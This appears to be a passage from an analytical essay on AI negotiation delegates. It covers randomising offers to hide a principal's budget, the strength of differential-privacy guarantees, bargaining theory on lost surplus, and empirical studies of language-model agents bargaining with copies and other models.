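Rani generated 3,000 synthetic negotiations with budgets between $2,000 and $8,000, then used a neural network and two decision-tree models (XGBoost and a random forest) to try to infer the budgets. A guess counted as correct if it came within 0.05 of the true budget on a normalised scale, which is about $300 if the scale runs from the lowest budget to the highest. Always guessing the middle of the scale would be right about 10% of the time.

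| Attacker | Accuracy without noise | Accuracy with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 83.3% | 40.2% |
| XGBoost | 81.7% | 38.5% |
| Neural network that adapts to the noise | not reported | 34.1% |
| Ordinary neural network | 83.0% | 32.5% |

With the noise, the share of successful negotiations fell from 97.0% to 90.4%, and the talks took about 1.43 times as long. The final price also rose from 0.890 to 0.908 of the buyer's budget, which is worse for the buyer. On a $5,000 budget, it means paying $4,540 instead of $4,450. Rani calls the ratio of price to budget "Nash surplus" and reports the increase as a slight improvement.

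Rani varied σ_max as well. The last column below converts the paper's surplus measure into what a buyer with a $5,000 budget would have left. (Accuracy is the average over the three attackers that don't adapt. These are separate runs, which is why the middle row differs a little from the results above.)

| σ_max | Attackers' accuracy | Successful negotiations | Left of a $5,000 budget |
|---|---|---|---|
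| 0.05 | 68.5% | 93.2% | $555 |
| 0.10 | 56.5% | 91.2% | $500 |
| 0.25 | 41.5% | 91.8% | $460 |
| 0.50 | 30.0% | 90.5% | $340 |
| 1.00 | 26.5% | 90.5% | $230 |

Rani attributes the rising prices to the clipping and presents them as a gain in utility. But the most private setting more than halves what the buyer keeps. That may still be worthwhile if he buys from the same seller again and the seller's knowing his budget would cost him more later, but the experiment doesn't cover repeated deals.

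### How strong the guarantee is

The paper proves that its mechanism is differentially private, and puts the cost of each round at Δ/σ_t. Here Δ is the greatest difference between two budgets that count as neighbours, which Rani sets to 1. The main experiment has three rounds, a σ_max of 0.25 and a floor of 0.05 below which the noise never falls. Rani doesn't state β. If it is 1, the standard deviations are 0.167, 0.083 and 0.05, and the total is

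ε = 6 + 12 + 20 = 38

For any other positive β, the total lies between 28 and 60. With an ε of 38, a set of offers can be up to 3 × 10^16 times as likely under one budget as under another. Near and Darais report a consensus that an ε of 1 or less gives strong protection in most cases. Many real systems have used values of up to 20, but in experiments the larger values haven't always given meaningful privacy. Rani's last round alone adds 20 to the total.

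Even 38 is too low, because Δ/σ_t simplifies the standard formula for bell-curve noise, which the paper also quotes. The full formula allows a small probability δ that the guarantee fails. With δ at one in 100,000, it makes each round's privacy loss almost five times as large. Rani also cites a theorem that can give a tighter total than simple addition, but it includes the squares of the rounds' losses, so its bound is looser when the losses are above 1.

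Rani acknowledges that the total may be large and calls it a worst case, which is a fair defence up to a point. If the normalised scale runs from 0 to 1, a Δ of 1 compares the lowest possible budget with the highest. For two budgets only 0.05 apart, the same shortcut gives a total of 1.9. The noise could therefore plausibly blur the difference between $5,000 and $5,300 but leave the difference between $3,000 and $7,000 obvious.

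However, the proof doesn't cover the mechanism Rani tested. It assumes the buyer's software clips offers at a public ceiling, but in the experiments the software clipped them at the buyer's private budget. An offer of $5,200 is then possible from a buyer with a budget of $5,300 but impossible from one with $5,000, which no finite ε allows. Rani points this out and recommends clipping at the public ceiling in actual use, although a buyer who did so would sometimes offer more than his budget.

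### An attacker that is a copy

Most of Rani's attackers learned from negotiations without noise and then faced negotiations with it, like a seller who doesn't know that the buyer has changed methods. The adaptive attacker was meant to address this limitation. Rani takes its small improvement over the ordinary neural network as a sign of robustness, but it wasn't the strongest attack available. At 34.1%, it did worse than both decision-tree programs, which hadn't adapted to the noise.

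A copy that knew the mechanism wouldn't have to learn from the wrong data. It could run the buyer's software with budgets it chose and generate as many noisy negotiations as it liked, each labeled with the true budget. It could also skip the training and calculate an estimate directly. If α and β are both 1, the copy knows the starting point of the path, and the noise is on the same scale as the tolerance, then after two rounds its best estimate would be within 0.05 of the budget about a third of the time, which is close to what Rani's attackers achieved.

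In the third round, the path reaches the budget and the noise is down to its floor. Half of the noisy offers would be above the budget, and the safety critic replaces those with the exact budget. If the copy guesses that the budget is slightly less than 0.05 above the last offer, it is right unless the noise falls below −0.10, so it succeeds about 98% of the time. With a public ceiling in place of the private one, it would succeed about 70% of the time.

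These figures follow from the published formulas and apply only to negotiations that reach the last round. Without noise, the last offer should have revealed the budget exactly, but Rani's attackers inferred it only 83% of the time. Many of the simulated talks may have ended early, or the software may differ from the formulas. It is safest to treat the reported 33% to 40% as a measure of how well three particular programs did, not as a bound on what an informed counterpart could do.

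Rani's attackers were also passive. They watched the offers but didn't make any, whereas a real counterpart can choose offers that help reveal the buyer's limit. A copy can simulate the buyer's delegate at each guessed limit, find the offer for which the simulated responses differ most, and make that offer next. Rani leaves active attackers to future work, along with those who combine evidence from several negotiations with the same agent. If a principal has its delegate buy the same item every month with the same limit, a copy gets more evidence each time.

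The synthetic buyers also sent no text that could reveal their limits. If code adds noise to the price and a language model writes the message around it, the model may still write "this is really my maximum" next to the randomised price. An opposing copy of the model can compute how likely those words are under each possible limit as easily as it can for the price.

The principal can keep its true limit out of the model's wording by not telling the model what it is. In the sale where 70% of buyers are high-value, code could make the 64% draw before the talks begin and write a limit of either 60 or 100 into the delegate's instructions. The delegate would then argue sincerely for the limit it was given, and no number of messages could reveal more than that limit. Even if the seller's copy read the instructions and found a limit of 60, it would put the probability that the buyer's true value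 was 100 at 60%, and would still ask 60. Outside this simple sale, the drawback is that a delegate given a limit of 60 would refuse a seller's final price of 70 even when its principal would gladly have paid it.

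## Failed deals and lost surplus

If a buyer values an item at 100 and the seller's cost is 0, a sale at 70 would give the buyer a gain of 30 and the seller a gain of 70. A buyer's delegate with a false limit of 60 would refuse that as a final price, and both gains would be lost. Paying too much, by contrast, transfers money from the buyer to the seller. A principal considering randomness therefore has to weigh the money it would keep from the other side against the gains both sides would lose when deals fail.

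### Random demands

Suppose two copies have to split 100. Each demands 40, 50 or 60 without seeing the other's demand. If the demands add up to 100 or less, each copy gets what it demanded. Otherwise both get nothing.

In one equilibrium, each copy demands 60 with probability 1/3 and 40 with probability 2/3. A demand of 40 always succeeds and earns 40. A demand of 60 succeeds only if the other copy demands 40, so it earns 2/3 × 60 = 40 on average. (A demand of 50 would earn about 33.) Both copies therefore expect 40, and on average they waste 20 of the 100:

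| Demands | Probability | Wasted when this happens | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 and 60 | 1/9 | 100 | 11.1 |
| 40 and 40 | 4/9 | 20 | 8.9 |
| 60 and 40 | 4/9 | 0 | 0.0 |

Breakdowns cause 11.1 of the loss, and the other 8.9 is money that nobody claimed. Counting failed deals would miss the unclaimed money completely.

In another equilibrium, the copies mix all three demands, choosing 40 with probability 2/3, 50 with probability 2/15 and 60 with probability 1/5. Each still gets only 40 on average. The copies can lose more of the surplus when the possible demands are more extreme. If the options are 20, 50 and 80, there is an equilibrium in which each copy demands 80 with probability 3/4 and 20 otherwise. Then 56% of negotiations fail, and the copies lose 60 of the 100 on average.

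If both copies predictably demand 50, they waste nothing. A copy that knows its counterpart will demand 50 can't exploit this, because it would get nothing by demanding 60 and only 40 by demanding 40.

Secrecy doesn't even help a copy that mixes. If its draw leaked, its counterpart would demand 60 whenever the draw was 40, and 40 whenever the draw was 60. The copy with the leak would then average 46.7 instead of 40, and its counterpart would average 53.3. (A public coin that decided who demands 60 would give each of them 50.)

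### Half-hidden types

Noise about a buyer's type can also waste surplus. In the 100/60 sale, the seller's delegate asks 60 unless it thinks the buyer's value is more than 60% likely to be 100. Suppose it gets one clue, "high" or "low", that is right with probability a whatever the buyer's type. If a is above 0.6, the delegate asks 100 after "high" and 60 after "low". A low-value buyer who produces a false "high" refuses the price of 100, and a trade worth 60 fails. Since half the buyers are low-value, the average waste is

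½ × (1 − a) × 60 = 30(1 − a)

| Accuracy of the clue | Seller earns | Buyer gains | Wasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% or less | 60 | 20 | 0 |
| Just over 60% | 60 | 8 | 12 |
| 80% | 70 | 4 | 6 |
| 100% | 80 | 0 | 0 |

Just above the threshold, the clue is worth almost nothing to the seller, but it reduces the buyer's average gain from 20 to 8, and the difference of 12 is lost to both sides. With a perfectly accurate clue, no surplus is lost, but the seller gets all of it.

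If each message from the buyer's delegate points to the buyer's true type 60% of the time, the average waste is zero after one message, 4.8 after two, 5.4 after four, 3.8 after twenty and 1.7 after fifty. The seller's delegate makes fewer mistakes as it learns more, so the waste eventually shrinks, but the high-value buyer's gain shrinks too.

Randomness can also prevent lost surplus. When 70% of buyers are high-value, a seller with no information about the buyer's type charges 100. Low-value buyers don't buy at that price, so an average of 18 in surplus is lost. The partial imitation described earlier brings these buyers back into the market and prevents the entire loss.

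### Losses without any randomness

Some trades fail even if neither delegate randomises. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that private information alone can make this unavoidable. Suppose the buyer's value and the seller's cost are independent draws from continuous distributions with overlapping ranges, and each side knows only its own number. Then no procedure can meet all four of these conditions:

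- The item changes hands exactly when the buyer values it more than the seller does.
- Each side does best by being honest if the other side is honest.
- Neither side expects to lose by taking part.
- Nobody outside the deal has to put in money.

The theorem covers haggling as well as formal mechanisms, because an honest-reporting procedure can reproduce the outcome of any equilibrium of any negotiation.

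Suppose a buyer and seller trade whenever the buyer's reported value exceeds the seller's reported cost, with the buyer paying the reported cost and the seller receiving the reported value. The buyer can't lower the price by understating their value, and the seller can't raise what they receive by overstating their cost, so both can safely be honest. But if the value is 70 and the cost is 50, the buyer pays 50, the seller receives 70, and somebody else has to supply the other 20. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that no procedure can guarantee the same trades without some subsidy.

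The theorem does not apply to the 100/60 sale because both delegates know from the start that trade is worthwhile, and a price of 60 is acceptable to every buyer. In a bicycle sale, the delegates may not know whether the buyer values the bicycle more than the seller does.

Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson analysed a simple procedure for such cases, also in 1983. The buyer's value v and the seller's cost c are equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, where 1 could stand for $100. Both sides submit a sealed price at the same time. If the buyer's bid is at least as high as the seller's ask, they trade at the midpoint. In one equilibrium,

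bid = 2v/3 + 1/12

ask = 2c/3 + 1/4

The bid reaches the ask only when v − c ≥ 1/4. If the buyer values the bicycle at $70 and the seller's cost is $50, the buyer bids $55, the seller asks $58.33, and a trade worth $20 fails. If the buyer's value is $90, the bid is $68.33 and they trade at $63.33.

For positive gains, the difference g = v − c has density 1 − g, so the average surplus available is

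∫ g(1 − g) dg (from 0 to 1) = 1/6

and the auction secures

∫ g(1 − g) dg (from 1/4 to 1) = 9/64

or about 84% of it. Only 56% of worthwhile trades take place, but the ones that fail are those with the least to gain. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that no unsubsidised procedure does better on average with these distributions.

In this equilibrium each side already knows the other's bidding formula, so they learn nothing more from being copies of the same model. The 16% loss comes entirely from neither side knowing the other's type.

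A fixed price of $50 that each side can only accept or refuse would secure 75% of the available surplus, about nine percentage points less than the auction. In return, neither side can move the price, so a delegate could not exploit even perfect knowledge of its counterpart's type.

### The added cost of noise

The auction makes it possible to separate the cost of noise from the cost of private information. Suppose the buyer's delegate tries to blur its type by raising or lowering each bid by $10 at random, though it never bids above the buyer's value. The seller's formula stays the same. The averages below include meetings where no trade takes place:

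| | Buyer's gain | Seller's gain | Total | Share of available surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every worthwhile trade, split evenly | $8.33 | $8.33 | $16.67 | 100% |
| Auction without noise | $7.03 | $7.03 | $14.06 | 84% |
| Auction with noisy bids | $6.36 | $6.89 | $13.25 | 79% |

Private information costs $2.60 per meeting and the noise costs another $0.82, of which the buyer bears $0.68. The noise does not protect the buyer here, because the seller has already named a price when the bid arrives. It could help the buyer only if the seller remembers the bid and uses it in a later sale.

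### Copies that can read each other's limits

If each copy could reliably see the other's true limit, the two could trade at the midpoint whenever the buyer's limit was above the seller's, and no surplus would be lost. Each side's expected gain would then be $8.33, compared with $7.03 in the auction.

A principal who already knows their own value may still refuse open limits. A buyer with a value of $50 expects to gain $6.25 with open limits and $3.13 from the auction, but one with a value of $100 expects $25 and $28.13. Buyers with values above about $85 prefer the auction, and so do sellers with costs below about $15. If only these buyers and sellers refuse, however, refusing reveals that they have a lot to gain from trade.

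Each delegate must also be able to read the other side's limit. If only the seller's delegate can, it may hold out for nearly all the surplus. Even if both can, the buyer may not want the seller to know the buyer's limit the next time they bargain.

Two delegates that show each other their instructions, or give both sets to a third copy that calculates the midpoint, still rely on what their principals wrote. A buyer who expects the seller's delegate to read the instructions can write a limit of $70 instead of $100. The theorem applies again because the written limit is a report that may be false. The copies would need evidence of the true limit, such as a resale contract that fixes what the buyer can earn from the item.

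### Agreement between language-model delegates

In practice, language-model delegates reach far more deals than the auction would suggest. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) had copies of nine models bargain over 2,160 supply contracts. The seller produced goods for 30 each and the buyer resold them for 60. The delegates had up to ten rounds to agree on a quantity and a total payment. The buyer's delegate knew whether average demand was 80 units or 40, while the seller's delegate knew only that the two were equally likely.

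The copies agreed in 98.9% of negotiations and secured 95.4% of the possible surplus. As in the demand game, much of the lost surplus came from negotiations that ended in a deal. Of the missing 4.6 percentage points, poor terms in otherwise profitable contracts caused 2.9, contracts that lost money for one side caused 0.6, and failed deals caused 1.1.

Delay lost more of the surplus, at least nominally. The delegates took 2.98 rounds on average, compared with 1.25 in the theoretical equilibrium. With the surplus shrinking each round by the discount factors stated in the prompts, the delegates kept 66.2% of it, compared with 96.4% in the equilibrium. Liang and Xu treat this as a stress test, because a round between language models lasts only seconds. Delay matters more if a manager has to approve each offer.

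Hiding a type may have wasted surplus too, because a high-demand buyer whose delegate imitates a low-demand one orders too little even when the deal closes. Liang and Xu classified the strategies in each negotiation and found that high-demand buyers' delegates imitated low-demand ones 13.8% of the time on average, while low-demand buyers' delegates imitated high-demand ones 1.3% of the time. High-demand buyers also contracted for 7.1% fewer goods than was efficient, though Liang and Xu warn that this shortfall alone doesn't prove that imitation caused it.

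Stronger models came closer to the optimum. The top model from each of the three providers always agreed with its copy, and together they secured 98.9% of the surplus. But copies did not always split it evenly. The buyer got 91% when both delegates were Qwen3-Max and 38% when both were GPT-5.2. When top models from different providers bargained with each other, they also agreed every time and secured 95.1% to 98.7% of the surplus, depending on the pair.

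*Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* allows a more direct comparison of pairs of copies with pairs of different models. In its tournament, five models from 2025 haggled over consumer goods in every combination of buyer and seller, with 400 worthwhile trades per pairing. The averages below for pairs of different models are computed from the published results for each pairing.

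| Model | Deals with a copy | Deals with other models | Buyer's share of surplus between copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 99.3% | 96.2% | 32.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 97.0% | 92.3% | 48.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96.5% | 93.6% | 36.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 95.0% | 94.5% | 38.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 89.0% | 91.1% | 29.8% |

Copies agreed in 95.4% of these negotiations and different models in 93.5%. Four of the five models agreed more often with a copy than with other models, so there is no sign that meeting a copy makes breakdowns more likely. The seller always posted the first price, which may help explain why sellers got more than half the surplus in all five copy pairings.

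These agreement rates are well above the 56% in the Chatterjee–Samuelson equilibrium, though the comparison is loose because many trades in the tournament had a wide range of acceptable prices. The delegates also conceded in ways that profit-maximising players might not. Extra deals of this kind may become rarer as delegates get better at holding out for a good price.

### Holding out for a better price

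The same paper also trained small models to bargain. After Qwen3-14B learned from recordings of a stronger model bargaining with itself, its share of the surplus as a seller against GPT-4.1 rose from 39% to 58% in the deals that closed. But the deal rate fell from 97% to 49%. Multiplying the two gives a rough measure of what the seller earned from all worthwhile trades, including the failed ones:

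| Qwen3-14B as seller | Deal rate | Its share in completed deals | Share of all worthwhile surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 97.3% | 39.4% | 38% |
| After imitation training | 49.3% | 58.0% | 29% |
| After further reinforcement learning | 99.0% | 40.2% | 40% |

The model that looked toughest in its completed deals earned its principal the least. GPT-4.1's share of all worthwhile surplus fell even further, from about 59% to 21%. The reinforcement learning restored the deals because it could reward a sale but gave no reward when the model walked away.

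Holding out doesn't have to mean fewer deals, however. In the tournament, o3 sellers opened at about three times their cost, while the other models opened at about twice theirs. The o3 sellers then conceded faster than the others, and they had the highest share of the surplus and the highest deal rate among sellers. A principal may therefore gain more from a better sequence of offers than from adding refusals.

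A high deal rate can also include bad deals. When o3 bought from GPT-4.1 and the item was worth less to the buyer than to the seller, GPT-4.1 sold below its limit 11.5% of the time. Two o3 copies made no such deals.

### Engines that randomise on purpose

*Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (De Avila-Armenta, Aquino-Ibarra and colleagues, 2026) tested nine bargaining programs that did not use language models in a simulated freight market. Two varied their offers so that counterparts couldn't learn their patterns. OPT made its calculated best offer more generous by a small seeded amount. OPT2 picked at random from a range of more generous offers whose estimated value was within 5% of the best offer's.

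This noise moves the price only in the counterpart's favor, so it costs the delegate money instead of causing refusals. The market's rules also barred delegates from taking back concessions, which made each generous draw permanent. The 5% limit applied to each offer, so losses could add up over as many as six turns. The limit depends on how well the program estimates its counterpart's chance of accepting.

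Both programs did well despite the noise. When supply and demand were balanced, both were in a statistically tied top group among carriers. OPT won a shipment in 79% of negotiations and OPT2 in 80%. Agreement rates would be higher, because a matching stage chose among the deals after the talks. The tournament didn't include versions of these programs without the noise, so it can't show how much the noise hurt the programs or whether it protected them.

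Nine language models with 1 to 72 billion parameters also took part. They lost significantly to OPT2 or to another strong program in 32 of 36 comparisons and won none. One of them, DeepSeek-R1 70B, won only 2.5% of its matches because its replies exceeded a 90-second limit on the workstation. Longer reasoning could cause the same problem for any delegate with a deadline.

Frequent refusals don't have to waste much surplus if the delegates can try again. In Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026), *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, groups of three traded coloured chips that were worth different amounts to each player. Each group was made up entirely of people, of copies of one language model, or of copies of a purpose-built statistical program. The statistical programs made self-interested offers that their counterparts often refused, yet they secured 74% to 80%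 of the possible gains. In the game with three colours, the better language-model groups secured 62% and people 59%. The language models mostly accepted each other's cautious offers and left more of the possible gains unclaimed.

None of these studies tested how the randomness of a language model's choices affected its deals. Liang and Xu fixed the temperature at 1.0. Qian and colleagues fixed it at 0.5 because they expected models to repeat a narrow set of trades at lower settings and produce invalid trades at higher ones. The consumer-goods tournament compared models and training methods, and de Avila-Armenta and colleagues ran the language models on default settings. The drop in successful negotiations in Rani's simulation is still the closest measurement of the losses from added noise.

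### Comparing the two losses

A principal can estimate both sides of the choice from a few numbers. Suppose a buyer normally gains $40 from a deal and the delegate closes 97% of them. Some share q of sellers' delegates can work out the buyer's limit and use it to take $20 of the gain. Noise would lower the success rate to 90.4%, worsen the price by $1 and prevent half of the exploitation. (The success rates are Rani's, and the other numbers are invented.) The buyer's expected gain is

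without noise: 0.97 × (40 − 20q)

with noise: 0.904 × (39 − 10q)

If no seller's delegate exploits the limit, noise costs the buyer about $3.50 per negotiation. The buyer does equally well with or without noise when q, the share of sellers' delegates that would exploit the limit, is about 34%, so the buyer should add noise only if q is higher.

That share may be low among current models, since the untrained delegates in *Used Car Salesbots?* did worse when they knew the other side's limit. It could rise quickly if sellers train their delegates for profit. A principal should therefore measure it with both an ordinary copy and a delegate trained to exploit the limit.

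The principal should also compare noise with plain firmness, which doesn't depend on hiding anything from a copy. Sadab, Hasnain and colleagues (2026), in *Receiver Decides Agent-to-Agent Negotiations*, ran 1,049 games in which one agent asked another for part of its $100. Which agent held the money explained 47% of the variation in how much it gave away, and which agent asked explained 2%. Agents that usually refused the opening request tended to lose least. Training a small model on the behaviour of two agents that never lost reduced what it gave away from 95% to 1%.

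Refusals waste nothing in that game, because the agent that refuses keeps the money. In a sale, the same firmness can prevent a trade, as it did for the trained Qwen3-14B seller. The principal should therefore test a firm delegate and a noisy one against the same counterparts, and compare what each earns across all negotiations, including the failed ones.

The noise level that is best for one principal may also leave the two worse off together. In the 100/60 sale, noise that reduces the clue's accuracy from 80% to just over 60% raises the buyer's average gain from 4 to 8 but lowers the seller's by 10, so their combined gain falls by 6. The buyer would choose that noise, but a marketplace that wants both sides to come back would prefer to do without it.
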